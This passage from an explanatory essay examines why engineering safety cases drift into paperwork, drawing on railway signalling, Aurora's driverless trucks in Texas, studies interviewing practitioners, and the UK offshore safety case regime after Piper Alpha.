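They give the example of a signalling system with a minor error in the way it calculated approach distances. The remedy was to let signallers cancel a route manually only if they knew that no train was approaching or that any approaching train had stopped. This restriction stayed in place for a long time because the people responsible decided not to update the approved system. In the terms of Hawkins's method, they answered a challenge with an operational rule, which signallers had to remember on every shift, when they could have changed the design once to correct the calculation.

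Security makes the problem more urgent, because railways may need software patches far more often than they normally update their signalling. Weits and Stanghellini say that patches sometimes end up on the same list as faults in the interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. They would handle security separately so that patches can be installed faster. This would help, but somebody would still have to check that a patch had not altered software the safety case relies on.

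Weits and Stanghellini also complain about deadlines. Under the standard, engineers manage safety throughout the project and the safety case summarises the results. In practice, they often see the safety case determine what safety work people do and when. People leave the work it needs until it is due, and may never do other safety work. In the last weeks the safety team chases verification reports, reads large numbers of emails, and checks whether anyone has updated a document without telling them. By then, people may have manufactured and installed equipment from drawings that are formally still drafts. If the assessor finds a gap at this point, the supplier is tempted to provide only the minimum evidence requested, because it is too late to improve anything.

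Weits and Stanghellini compare the safety case to a final exam that the candidate may prepare for only lightly. The customer can't easily see how the supplier manages safety, so it relies on the safety case, which makes it easier for the supplier to postpone the work. The backlog then makes the approved version harder to update. Corrections pile up in a log, where people find and record the same bugs several times, so the customer knows even less about the system's real condition.

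All this is testimony from two practitioners, Weits and Stanghellini. They say they simplified their examples and exaggerated the argument, and they call the paper partly a work of fiction. They don't count how many projects suffered or how many corrections came late. Still, the mechanism is believable because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. In their experience, the people who wrote these safety cases were also closely involved in the projects, not distant consultants.

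One proposed remedy is for suppliers to keep hazard records, test results and the list of current versions constantly up to date, so that the safety case is an extract from those records on a given day. Wim Coenraad, a signalling engineer, wrote in 2009 that a supplier with proper processes should need no more than ten pages and two weeks for a safety case. The assessor would look mainly at the processes.

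This would make small changes much cheaper. But evidence that a supplier follows its processes is not an argument that a particular system is safe. An extract from a database could easily lack the reasoning that Kelly found missing from many safety cases. An assessor who mainly examines processes also has fewer chances to object to a specific design.

### Aurora's driverless trucks

A company that wanted to run driverless trucks in Texas in 2025 did not need a regulator to accept its safety case. Texas, like most American states, already allowed driverless vehicles, as The Robot Report noted that spring. The federal road safety agency encourages companies to publish a safety self-assessment but does not require it.

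The main standard for such safety cases, UL 4600, is voluntary too. The American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020. It calls for a safety case from the developer of an autonomous vehicle and lists topics the case should cover. It doesn't set a pass mark for how well the vehicle must drive, so the developer has to decide what is good enough and argue for it.

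Aurora makes the hardware and software that drive trucks built by established manufacturers. In late 2024, it promised, "We will not launch driverless operations until our safety case is closed." Aurora set this condition for itself, as some AI companies have done for training their models, and could have withdrawn it.

Aurora writes a separate safety case for each kind of use, according to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). While a human operator sits in the cab, the case can rely on claims about how Aurora hires and trains operators and whether they can take control in time. Once Aurora removes the operator, those claims no longer apply, and the case must instead show, for example, that the truck can detect a burst tyre and pull over by itself. The first driverless case covered only the route between Dallas and Houston.

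Aurora tracked its progress with an "Autonomy Readiness Measure", a weighted percentage of how complete the claims in its safety case were. At the end of October 2024 the measure stood at 97% (Aurora, *Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter*, 2024). The company still had to validate parts of the driving on ordinary streets and some rarer kinds of roadworks, and to close a small number of claims about redundant systems on the truck. It had planned to launch by the end of 2024 but postponed until April 2025 to finish this work (ABC News, *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April*). By February 2025 the measure had reached 99% (Aurora, *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter*, 2025).

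A score of 97% measures how much of the planned argument is complete, not how safe the truck is, and the missing part could be the most important. If the claim about backup brakes had a small weight, for example, a truck with unproven backup brakes could still score in the high nineties. Aurora also published the share of loads that needed no on-site help, which was 80% in the third quarter of 2024. This is largely a commercial measure, since a flat tyre counts against it.

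The postponement is some evidence that the safety case influenced the decision. Aurora had given investors a date and missed it to complete the validation. But Aurora expected the delay to have a negligible financial effect. It planned to begin with one driverless truck and build up to at most ten, and it had just raised $483 million. Outsiders can't tell whether its managers would have waited if money had been running out. The trucks may also not have been ready, in which case an ordinary test plan would have caused the same delay.

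These managers made up Aurora's Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders responsible for risk and safety. Staff in charge of each process reviewed the safety case, the test results and the operating procedures, and the board made the launch decision based on what Aurora calls a "holistic assessment of safety". If the system fails to meet a requirement, Aurora can resolve or mitigate the risk, or the board can accept it. A closed safety case can therefore contain risks that the company knows about and has accepted. A nuclear operator can also argue that a remaining risk is tolerable, but ONR can disagree.

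Aurora closed its safety case and began regular driverless deliveries in the spring of 2025. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas* reports that it had covered over 1,200 miles without a driver by the time of the announcement. Less than three weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Paccar, which made the truck, had asked for this because the truck contained some prototype parts, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora keeps person in the driver's seat for driverless hauls*. The observer, who had ridden in the back on some trips, moved to the front but did not drive.

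In *Updating our driverless operations*, Aurora insisted that safe operation didn't require the change Paccar wanted, and pointed to the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind its safety case. It agreed anyway, out of respect for a long-standing partner. The safety case had persuaded Aurora's board, but Paccar had doubts about its own parts and could still get a change that the safety case did not call for. Nobody has shown that Paccar was right about the risk, but Aurora needed its trucks, which gave Paccar an influence over the launch that no safety regulator had.

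In 2026, Edge Case, a company that advises on the safety of autonomous systems, spent three months auditing Aurora's safety case against UL 4600 and other benchmarks. It examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose itself, and concluded that the case was well structured and actively maintained. Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says that he doesn't select projects or influence reports. The audit came about a year too late to affect the first launch. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has also audited the safety case programme of the robotaxi company Waymo, according to Waymo (2025).

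Aurora has since grown quickly. It had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026 and had agreed to supply 500 vehicles to one freight carrier (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). In July it launched a second generation of trucks, and the company that equips them aims to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). In August, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). California, unlike Texas, required Aurora to get a state permit before testing.

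Each new route or software capability goes through Aurora's internal release process, which is meant to keep the safety case closed. The company expects later routes to take less time because most of the software carries over. Aurora's *Guiding the industry* says that the company's releases since the launch would have been much harder without the safety case. The signalling engineers had the opposite experience. Aurora has an interest in praising its own method, but it also doesn't have to wait for an outside assessor each time.

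### The price of reopening an approved case

| | British nuclear site | Railway signalling | Aurora in Texas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety case | The operator | The supplier | Aurora |
| Who judges it | The operator's own reviewers, and ONR where it chooses | An independent assessor, usually followed by the national safety authority | Aurora's Safety Review Board |
| What the judge can stop | Construction, start-up, modification or operation | The start of service | A driverless launch or a new release |
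| What happens after a change | The operator classifies the change, and ONR may require consent | The supplier repeats the assessment or shows that the change is insignificant | Aurora runs its internal release process again |

The more independent the judge of a safety case, the harder it is for a company to ignore a bad argument, and the more work it usually takes to get a revised one accepted. Improvements require this work as well as harmful changes. Suppose a correction to a signalling system takes one week of engineering and 13 weeks of re-approval. An engineer who would happily spend a week on a small improvement is unlikely to get permission to spend 14. If the supplier submits 12 corrections together, the total falls to 25 weeks, or about two per correction. But if a new correction comes up every month, the first one waits 11 months for the last and another three for approval, while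 the railway runs with known faults.

Approval also discourages engineers from looking for faults. Finding a weak point in the argument beforehand may save the project from a refusal, but finding it afterwards could mean months of extra work for colleagues who thought they had finished.

But companies should not be able to change approved systems freely. A proper review of the modification at Flixborough might have prevented the explosion. Offshore operators, who also need the regulator to accept their safety cases, face the same tension when they modify a platform.

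Sorting changes by risk, as the nuclear licence conditions require, reduces the work needed for minor ones. But someone must be able to recognise a minor change, which Weits and Stanghellini say is difficult in signalling. A well-organised argument can help, because engineers can reopen only the claims that the change affects, provided the assessor agrees to review only those.

Scheduled reviews also help a safety case influence decisions. A nuclear operator has to re-examine its safety case about every ten years, so it can't avoid that expense by leaving the plant unchanged. An improvement that an engineer proposes shortly before the review adds much less expense than one proposed the year after.

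## Why safety cases drift into paperwork

The signalling engineers found that the cost of reopening an approved safety case discourages people from looking for faults in it. People face similar pressures earlier, while they are still writing the argument. Most of them gain more from reassuring readers than from probing for faults, even if all of them are honest and care about safety.

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury, from safety work, which is whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as holding audits or writing safety cases. A company can do a lot of safety work without making anybody safer. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure, people rely on evidence of safety work instead. For example, an operator can more easily show an inspector a hazard log and 400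 pages of analysis than prove that it prevented an explosion.

Rae and Provan call safety work primarily a performance, but one that companies may need to give even when it prevents no injuries, because a company couldn't stay in business if it failed to convince outsiders that it was doing enough for safety.

### Kelly's seven traps

In 2008 Tim Kelly wrote a short newsletter article called "Are Safety Cases Working?", which lists seven ways in which they fail. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the regulator of British military flying, summarises them:

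- The apologetic safety case: the authors start after the design is final and explain away its faults. Kelly's parody runs, "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..."
- The document-centric view: the company sets out to produce a document, when what it needs is an argument.
- The approximation to the truth: a diagram claims that the company has acceptably mitigated every hazard and refers readers to the hazard log, where matters are less tidy.
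- The prescriptive safety case: the authors work through a standard clause by clause, or reuse a familiar structure, without asking what is different about this system.
- Shelf-ware: nobody opens the safety case again after its acceptance.
- The imbalance of skills: companies see that they need people to write safety cases, but often forget that somebody must be able to challenge them.
- The illusion of pictures: readers trust a big, colourful diagram without checking the reasoning in it.

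Kelly thought the document-centric view was perhaps the biggest of the traps he listed, and early Ministry of Defence advice had encouraged it by defining a safety case as a set of documentation. The Military Aviation Authority admits that, despite good intentions, military safety cases have all too often been stores of evidence with no argument connecting it to the claim. Hawkins was still warning about shelf-ware in 2025. Competent people have known about these traps for a long time and still fall into them, probably because of their incentives.

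### Approval is what companies reward

A railway or a chemical plant earns nothing until it has permission to run, so project managers treat permission as the goal. According to Weits and Stanghellini, managers of signalling projects track two simple milestones, the completion of the safety case and its acceptance by the independent assessor. Good measures of safety management are hard to define, so the managers press people to cooperate only when the delivery date is close. A team that finds and fixes a serious fault gets the same approval as a team that finds none, and may get it later.

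*The many faces of safety cases* (Stålhane and Myklebust, 2023) says that companies often use a safety case to absolve themselves of blame, which gives its writer the same role as the company's lawyer. Like a good defence lawyer, a writer in that role doesn't volunteer the weak points of the case.

Fear of rejection can also affect the plant's design. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) reported to the prime minister on why British nuclear projects are so expensive. According to Nuclear Engineering International, his taskforce saw many costly, risk-averse measures and suspected that some companies adopted them to get a safety case accepted "right first time" and avoid the cost of reapplying. In such a project the safety case does drive engineering decisions, but engineers choose what will pass most easily, which may not be the best way to spend money on reducing risk. The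 UK government has accepted the principle of all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, so the incentives at nuclear sites may change.

### The price of a candid doubt

ONR warns its inspectors about safety cases that reflect a "good news culture". Such cases play down difficulties or argue them away. The expert judgement they cite usually supports the claim without any need for further work. Sometimes they treat an early assumption as fact in later chapters, for example that two safety systems are far enough apart for one to survive a fire. They may also use an impressive calculation of accident probabilities, based on poor data, to justify doing nothing.

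An invented example, with invented numbers, shows why a company might prefer good news. A company is about to submit the safety case for a new chemical plant, and one of its engineers doubts that a relief valve could cope with a rare surge in pressure. If the company discloses the doubt, the valve will certainly be fixed, at a cost we ignore here, but there is a 50% chance that the regulator will delay the opening by three months. Each month of delay costs £10m, so the expected cost of disclosure is half of £30m, or £15m.

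If the company says nothing, the plant opens on time, with a 1% chance that the valve will one day cause an accident that costs the company £500m. That is an expected cost of £5m, so silence saves the company £10m on average. But the company wouldn't bear all the harm. The accident would cost everyone affected a total of £2bn, so the expected cost of silence is £20m.

| | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to everyone |
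|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | £5m | £20m |
| Disclose the doubt at approval | £15m | £15m |
| Raise the doubt during design and fix the valve for £1m | £1m | £1m |

At approval, the company does best by keeping quiet, even though speaking up would be best for everyone taken together. This conflict disappears during design, because the £1m cost is less than the expected loss from the accident, whether that loss is counted for the company alone or for everyone.

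At approval, the company gains from disclosing doubts only if the chance of an accident is above 3%, while society as a whole gains at anything above 0.75%. Between those figures, a company that follows its own financial interest will hide doubts that the public would want to hear. During design, the company gains from fixing the valve at any chance above 0.2%.

In reality nobody would know that the chance was 1%. A manager who hopes it is much lower has even less reason to speak, and by staying silent avoids the investigation that might correct this guess. The manager's interests may also differ from the company's. A delay would hurt this year's bonus, but the accident might happen after the manager has retired.

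A capable assessor can make hiding a doubt cost more than disclosing it. Suppose the assessor has a 20% chance of discovering the doubt, and would then distrust the company enough to delay the plant by six months. The expected cost of silence is now £12m for delay, plus £4m for accidents in the cases where nobody finds the flaw. The total of £16m is slightly more than the cost of disclosure. Kelly's imbalance of skills matters so much because a company loses little by leaving out what assessors can't find. In *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*, an episode of their podcast, Provan and Rae discuss the possibility that the analysis of a complex system is so hard to follow that the regulator has to pay a third party just to read it.

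### Writers from outside

Writing a convincing safety argument takes skills that many companies lack, so they hire a consultant. The consultant tends to arrive once a design exists, has no authority to change it, and may never have seen the plant in operation. The client is paying for a document and hopes the consultant will conclude that the system is safe.

Each of these steps encourages long, reassuring safety cases. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases were often long to justify the invoice and give the report a "thud factor", and that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them. At the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, an assistant chief inspector of railways had already testified from personal experience that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Weits and Stanghellini cite a speaker at a 2018 symposium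 in Singapore who had found that companies were still outsourcing the work to people unfamiliar with both the company and the facility.

Provan and Rae compare the relationship to management certification, where a company pays the firm that certifies it, so the certifier has an interest in giving the company what it wants. But consultants are only part of the problem, since the signalling suppliers had the same last-minute rush with safety cases they wrote in-house.

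### Every reviewer wants more detail

A large safety case has many specialist reviewers, and each asks for more about their own field, such as fire or software. Each request is reasonable and takes almost no effort to make, whereas a reviewer who lets a gap through may be blamed for it later. The author usually finds it quicker to add a section than to argue that nobody needs it. The document grows over several rounds of review because nobody has the job of taking things out.

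In the 1990s, Wilson and colleagues noticed that certification standards were demanding more extensive and detailed analysis, which was making safety cases larger and more expensive. Offshore operators had the same experience. Some authors also add material nobody asked for. Stålhane and Myklebust heard of safety cases that served as a "garbage can" for every concern anyone had, relevant or not, as a precaution.

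Extra detail can weaken a safety case's argument. ONR describes large safety cases made up of many documents that reviewers approve one at a time, after which everybody assumes the whole is sound. But two documents can each be correct on its own and still rest on incompatible assumptions, and a reviewer who sees only one won't notice.

### A late start leaves only a defence

According to the Military Aviation Authority's summary of Kelly, a company that starts its safety case after the design is final and then discovers a serious fault has three options. It can redesign the system, which may be economically or politically unacceptable by then. It can restrict how people use the system, which makes the product less valuable. Or it can write an "apologetic safety case" by piecing together whatever evidence is available, the only option that avoids both the expense of a redesign and restrictions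 on the product.

Missing evidence has a similar effect. In an imaginary conversation by Weits and Stanghellini, a safety manager asks when a signalling project will run its postponed tests, and makes no progress until the safety case is due the following month. The project manager then asks which of the tests are "minimally needed for the safety case". Earlier in the project, engineers could have used the tests to find out what to fix, but now the purpose of the tests is to complete a document.

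### Managers can count documents

Major accidents are too rare for a manager to judge from them whether safety work is succeeding. If a plant can expect one major accident in 1,000 years, a manager who runs it for five years has about a 99.5% chance of seeing none. If the manager's decisions double the risk, that chance is still about 99%, so the manager can't tell from the lack of major accidents whether the plant became more dangerous.

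Documents are easy to count. A manager can report that the team has closed 90% of the actions in the hazard log and delivered the safety case on time, and staff will give priority to the work that appears in such reports. Auditors may not correct this. Haddon-Cave quotes a former inspector of railways who told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom checked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

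*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found something similar in people whose whole job is safety. They concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and social activities. They found it hard to get physical changes made in their organisations, and often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve.

### What practitioners told interviewers

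Two small interview studies give some idea of how common these problems are. Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed 35 risk experts from 17 companies and other organisations, 13 of them in Norway and Sweden. More than 15 of the experts had worked as assessors and more than 15 had written safety cases, and many had done both.

| What the companies said | Companies, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Work on the safety case should start as early as possible | 13 |
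| A safety case helps people communicate | 13 |
| A safety case is needed to show compliance with standards and regulations | 10 |
| They keep a record of how the product and the safety case relate | 8 |
| They develop the safety case continuously alongside the product | 3 |

Only ten companies gave a reason for writing a safety case, and all ten gave compliance. One company said that a safety case proves nothing and only describes how its staff worked. Thirteen companies favoured an early start, but only three companies kept working on the safety case throughout development. Most of these companies knew the standard advice, so ignorance doesn't explain why so few followed it.

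The figure of eight is also worrying, because without such a record the safety case may gradually stop matching the system as it changes.

Eleven companies, however, wanted to draft the safety case before the safety plan, so that its claims and missing proof would help them decide what safety work to do. Five preferred to write the plan first and use the safety case to show that they had carried it out. Stålhane and Myklebust acknowledge that they interviewed nobody who did practical work on a safety-critical system, such as a software developer or a mechanical engineer, so their results can't show whether designers noticed any guidance from the safety case.

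*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, the 2018 study by Cheng and colleagues, includes only two developers. The researchers invited 45 people and nine agreed: the two developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from an American federal agency and two university researchers. They had between six and 25 years of experience in fields such as medical devices, railways and aviation.

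Seven of the nine said that a safety case helped developers and assessors communicate. Three, including both developers, said that it made the team think more rigorously about safety. One analyst said that writing an argument down leads to the question, "That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" In a follow-up survey, participants rated both benefits 3.86 out of 5 for importance. They rated finding their way around large safety cases as the biggest of seven difficulties, which fits the account of reviewers who keep asking for more.

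Cheng and colleagues report a more positive view of safety cases than the Scandinavian interviews do, partly because the questions differed. The interviews asked companies why they produced safety cases, while Cheng's study asked participants what they got out of them. A company can write a safety case to satisfy a regulator and still learn something from it. The 36 people who didn't take part in Cheng's study may also have been less enthusiastic than the nine who did. Even so, the two studies agree about timing. Seven of Cheng's nine participants recommended starting early and updating often, and the researchers note that the literature often repeats this advice but people rarely follow it.

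### Without a legal duty

A regulator could reply that a safety case written for compliance is still better than none, and that many companies would write none without a legal duty. The history supports this. Provan and Rae say that safety cases came from regulators' practical needs rather than from a theory of safety. After major accidents, regulators couldn't learn enough about complicated plants to control them by inspection, so they made companies prove that they were managing safety properly. Britain responded similarly to the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017. It extended the duty to high-rise housing in October 2023, according to AmSECT, a professional society for staff who run heart-lung machines.

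Aurora wrote a safety case for its trucks without being required to, but it had a new technology to sell to a skeptical public. A company with a familiar product and no recent accidents has less to gain from writing one. The reply is right about why the duty should exist, but companies that have a safety case because of the duty still need another reason to learn from it.

### Which remedies change the incentives

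The remedies for paper safety rest mostly on experience and common sense. Habli and colleagues point out that trials are so difficult partly because assuring a system's safety is already expensive, and senior managers are unlikely to pay for doing it twice to compare methods. We can still ask which of the incentives each remedy would change.

The easiest remedy to demand is a shorter safety case. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite" (SHAPED). In the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, Lord Cullen thought that a safety case could simply refer to the methods used and where to find the details. A page limit would restrain reviewers, since each new paragraph would have to replace something else, and somebody would have to decide which hazards matter most. But a company can leave a doubt out of 20 pages as easily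 as out of 2,000, and the limit gives it an excuse. ONR's rule may be better. It is that companies should explain potential weaknesses openly, for example in the summary, where decision-makers will read them.

In-house authors work close to the designers, so a doubt is more likely to come up while the problem still costs £1m to fix. A report for the Ladbroke Grove inquiry argued that employees who help to produce a safety case feel more committed to it, and several senior executives testified that they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. However, an employee depends on the safety case being approved at least as much as a consultant does. Provan and Rae describe two rival theories, that outsiders find more faults because they are independent, and that insiders find more because they understand the system. Both theories predict improvements to the design,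 so researchers could check which kind of author produces them. Until someone does, it is sensible for insiders to write the argument and for outsiders to attack it, paid the same whatever they find.

A company could also keep two documents: a working safety case for its engineers, full of open questions, and a tidier report for the regulator. This would apply the distinction between a safety case and a safety case report, and it would free the engineers from having to write like lawyers. But the two could diverge, leaving the regulator to approve a system that exists only in the report. Weits and Stanghellini have seen safety teams keep their own lists of assumptions and caveats, separate from the project's records, and regard this as a fault. The arrangement would be safer if the company had to extract the report from the working version and inspectors could ask to see both. But engineers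 may then become careful about what they write in the working version too.

Protected dissent means that an engineer can record a doubt, and take it to somebody with the power to stop the work, without suffering for it. Assigning dissent as a task is one way to reduce the personal risk. Stålhane and Myklebust suggest a "negative safety case", which starts from the claim "The system is unsafe if...". No standard currently requires one. Weits and Stanghellini want safety managers to be willing to block the next stage of a project, though they wonder how to keep those managers from taking over the project. Some power to block work seems necessary, because Provan and colleagues found that line managers' objectives took priority over safety professionals' advice.

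Protecting the engineer doesn't protect the company, however. Once the doubt about the valve reaches the directors, they still face an expected cost of £15m for disclosing it and £5m for keeping quiet. A regulator could change that by delaying fewer of the plants whose owners disclose a doubt. If the chance of a delay fell from 50% to 10%, the expected cost of disclosure would fall to £3m, less than that of keeping quiet. But the regulator would then have to let most of these plants open with the doubt unresolved and trust their owners to resolve it afterwards, which could lead to more of the vague action plans that ONR already complains about.

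## Offshore oil and gas after Piper Alpha

British offshore oil and gas is a good test of whether these incentives prevail. Since the end of November 1995, no company has been allowed to run an installation in British waters unless the regulator has accepted its safety case. Officials evaluated the regime in 1995 and 2020, and a consultancy reviewed the literature on it in 2003.

### The disaster and the Cullen report

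On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on the Piper Alpha platform, north-east of Aberdeen, removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening another pump failed, and the night shift, who didn't know about the missing valve, started the first one. Gas condensate, a light flammable liquid, leaked out and exploded. An oil fire followed, and its heat burst the pipelines that carried gas between Piper Alpha and neighbouring platforms. The fire pumps could start automatically, but the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers in the water, and nobody could reach the pumps after the explosion. Many people gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, but smoke prevented the helicopters from landing and killed most of those who stayed in the block. In all, 167 people died, two of them rescuers.

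Lord Cullen reported in November 1990 and made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the first was to require every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The operator would show that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, and that its safety management system could keep the installation's design and operation safe. Cullen also wanted operators to audit that system regularly and the regulator to check some of the audits.

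Cullen wanted the safety case to convince the operating company before it convinced the regulator. Because no law can make managers believe their own safety case, the 1992 regulations could only require companies to convince the regulator.

### Who ordered the valves and refuges

Companies started changing their platforms before they had to write safety cases. The most expensive item was the emergency shutdown valve, which closes off a pipeline so that the oil or gas in it can't feed a fire on the platform. The Department of Energy made these valves compulsory in 1989, the year before Cullen reported. The rule was prescriptive, so companies could comply without arguing that their platforms were safe.

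HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) includes spending figures from 19 companies:

| Item | Spending (£m) | Years | Main reason for the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown valves | 465 | 1988–92 | The 1989 valve regulations |
| Other physical work, such as fire protection and gas detection | 289 | 1988–92 | The companies' own studies and Cullen's expected or actual recommendations |
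| Temporary refuges | 202 | 1992–95 | Cullen's recommendations and the safety case regulations |
| Moving or separating living quarters | 121 | 1992–95 | The same |
| More shutdown valves, including some on the seabed | 78 | 1992–95 | The same |
| Gas detection | 70 | 1992–95 | The same |
| Other physical work | 310 | 1992–95 | The same |
| Writing and revising safety cases | 134 | 1992–95 | The safety case regulations |

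A temporary refuge is a space that protects people from fire and smoke until they can leave the platform. Between 1992 and 1995, the companies spent almost six times as much on refuges and other physical work as on the safety cases themselves. This suggests that the regulations produced more than paperwork.

It is less clear how much of the work happened because of safety cases. Many companies told the researchers that they couldn't easily separate the effect of the regulations from that of the Cullen report, their own initiatives or normal business. The evaluation attributes about £1bn of these companies' spending to the regulations, slightly more than the total they reported for 1992 to 1995. It therefore attributes the entire cost of the refuges to the regulations. But Cullen had also recommended refuges, and some companies might have built them on his recommendation alone.

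A safety case could still affect how good a refuge was. While assessing one platform's case, HSE questioned whether the emergency power supply for the refuge's ventilation was reliable, and the operator modified the supply. Under a rule that only required a refuge, a company could have complied without anyone asking about the power supply.

According to the evaluation, complying with the safety case regulations cost the whole industry £1.2bn to £1.4bn by the end of 1995. HSE had forecast £1.2bn to £2bn. The total cost of responding to Piper Alpha, including the shutdown valves, was £2.3bn to £2.6bn.

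### What managers and workers told the researchers

The evaluation consists of five studies. HSE staff did two, one on how companies submitted safety cases and the results of the assessments, and one on risk. Aberdeen University researchers did the other three: a survey of senior managers, a survey of offshore workers and a study of the costs of compliance. HSE had no part in choosing the companies, so that managers would speak frankly.

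The managers came from 21 companies, of which 16 ran oil and gas platforms and five owned drilling rigs. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. About a third of the 21 had developed their safety management systems in response, and two more had changed theirs. Of the other 12 companies, ten named the Cullen report as the main influence. The regulations put Cullen's proposals into law, so these companies may have acted before the law required them to. One manager called the regulations a "happy coincidence" for work already under way.

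Most managers thought changes in attitudes, procedures and management mattered more than the new equipment, although the equipment cost far more. They reasoned that a fire wall helps only in a rare disaster, while better management affects every working day. One manager said, "The Safety Case Regulations forced us to go back to first ...", which is roughly what Cullen had hoped for.

Managers also complained about paperwork. Drilling companies doubted that rules written after a fire on a production platform suited their rigs. One company had to write separate safety cases for rigs with identical designs. Small companies felt the burden most, and three smaller companies were too busy to take part in the survey, so it may understate these complaints.

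The companies reported less than £20m in financial benefits up to 1995. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6bn to £4.6bn over 15 years, mostly from fewer accidents, and had warned that they would be modest at first. All the companies insisted there were other benefits they couldn't quantify.

The researchers also collected 1,102 questionnaires from workers on their way to the installations. Of these workers, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. Only eight said it made them less confident. But more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases, so some of this confidence was in a document they believed was the regulator's work.

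### How HSE arrived at a 70% fall in risk

The evaluation's best-known figure comes from its third annex. HSE's staff looked for safety cases that gave enough data on risk before and after planned improvements, and found 13. The installations they covered employed about 2,250 people, or 8% of the offshore workforce.

For each installation, the operator had estimated the individual risk, which is the chance that a given worker would die there in a year. HSE multiplied this by the number of workers, including the crew on leave, to get the expected number of deaths a year. One platform from 1978 had 155 people on board at a time and about 310 workers in total. Its individual risk fell from 3.9 in 1,000 before the improvements to 0.83 in 1,000 after them, so its expected deaths fell from about 1.2 a year to 0.26. Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about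 70%.

The fall in average individual risk is the same if every worker counts equally. Baily (1996), an HSE inspector, used this form of the figure in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* and wrote that the safety case regime had already reduced the risk by that much. The annex, however, calls the fall a "predicted potential", achievable only once the operators had finished the planned work, and says that other regulations and commercial changes probably contributed too.

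The operators' staff and contractors calculated all the figures for the safety cases, which were meant to show that the risk was acceptable. HSE argued that many of the uncertainties would cancel out in a comparison of before and after. This is true of some errors. If an operator overestimates every risk by half, the percentage fall is still correct. But an error about the improvement doesn't cancel out. Suppose an operator expects a new fire wall to prevent nine deaths in ten, but in a real fire it would prevent only five. The predicted fall is 90% and the true one is 50%, and a reader couldn't detect the difference from the safety case.

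The sample was also probably skewed towards installations with more improvements to report, because HSE could use only safety cases with figures for before and after remedial work. Three platforms from the 1970s account for 82% of the fall, and their operators were modifying them heavily, partly for commercial reasons. If each of the 13 installations counts equally, the average fall is just under 50%. A small installation that people visited only for maintenance had the highest individual risk, and its operator predicted no reduction.

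Even the starting figure looks doubtful. If these installations were typical, four expected deaths a year among 8% of the workforce would mean 50 a year across the industry, or a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Britain had had one disaster on that scale in about two decades of offshore oil production. The 13 installations may have been unusually dangerous, or the operators may have overestimated the risk. Either way, the 70% is the companies' forecast of what their own improvements would achieve and does not measure the effect of safety cases.

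### No refusals

By the deadline of 30 November 1995, HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none. According to Baily, HSE accepted many of them only after the operator had committed to a major programme of improvements.

HSE was under pressure to accept safety cases. An installation without an accepted case would have had to stop operating, and HSE used the number of acceptances as a main measure of how well the regime was working. By the end of March 1995 it had completed 92 of the 118 assessments planned by then and accepted 89 cases. It accepted the other 136 in the next eight months.

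The lack of refusals doesn't prove that the assessments were lax, because HSE always gave operators the chance to resolve problems before rejecting a safety case. In one case, an objection had the same effect as a refusal, though it doesn't count as one. HSE said that the owner of a drilling rig had neither shown that the risks were tolerable nor committed to upgrades, so the owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

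HSE raised its objections in formal "issue notes". By March 1995 it had sent 13 notes about problems that had to be resolved before acceptance, and 575 about problems that might prevent it. The HSE evaluation looked at what happened after the notes on a small number of safety cases:

- About 10% led to tangible improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management systems.
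- About 45% led the operator to clarify its argument.
- About 45% led it to supply more information.

Nine in ten notes therefore led to changes only in the documents. Some of the others led to substantial changes. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, another agreed to modify or replace a riser (the pipe that connects a platform to the seabed), and a rig owner promised more heat protection on the route to the lifeboats. The major changes cost between about £10,000 and £8m each. HSE thought that its indirect influence might be at least as great, because companies that expected a thorough assessment had a reason to find and fix problems beforehand. That is plausible, but HSE admitted that it couldn't easily quantify this influence.

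HSE had less influence over new designs. It had received 13 safety cases for installations still at the design stage, but some arrived too late for its assessment to affect the project much. HSE blamed this partly on the regulations being new and partly on how detailed some of the safety cases were, since an operator can't describe a design in detail until engineers have settled most of it.

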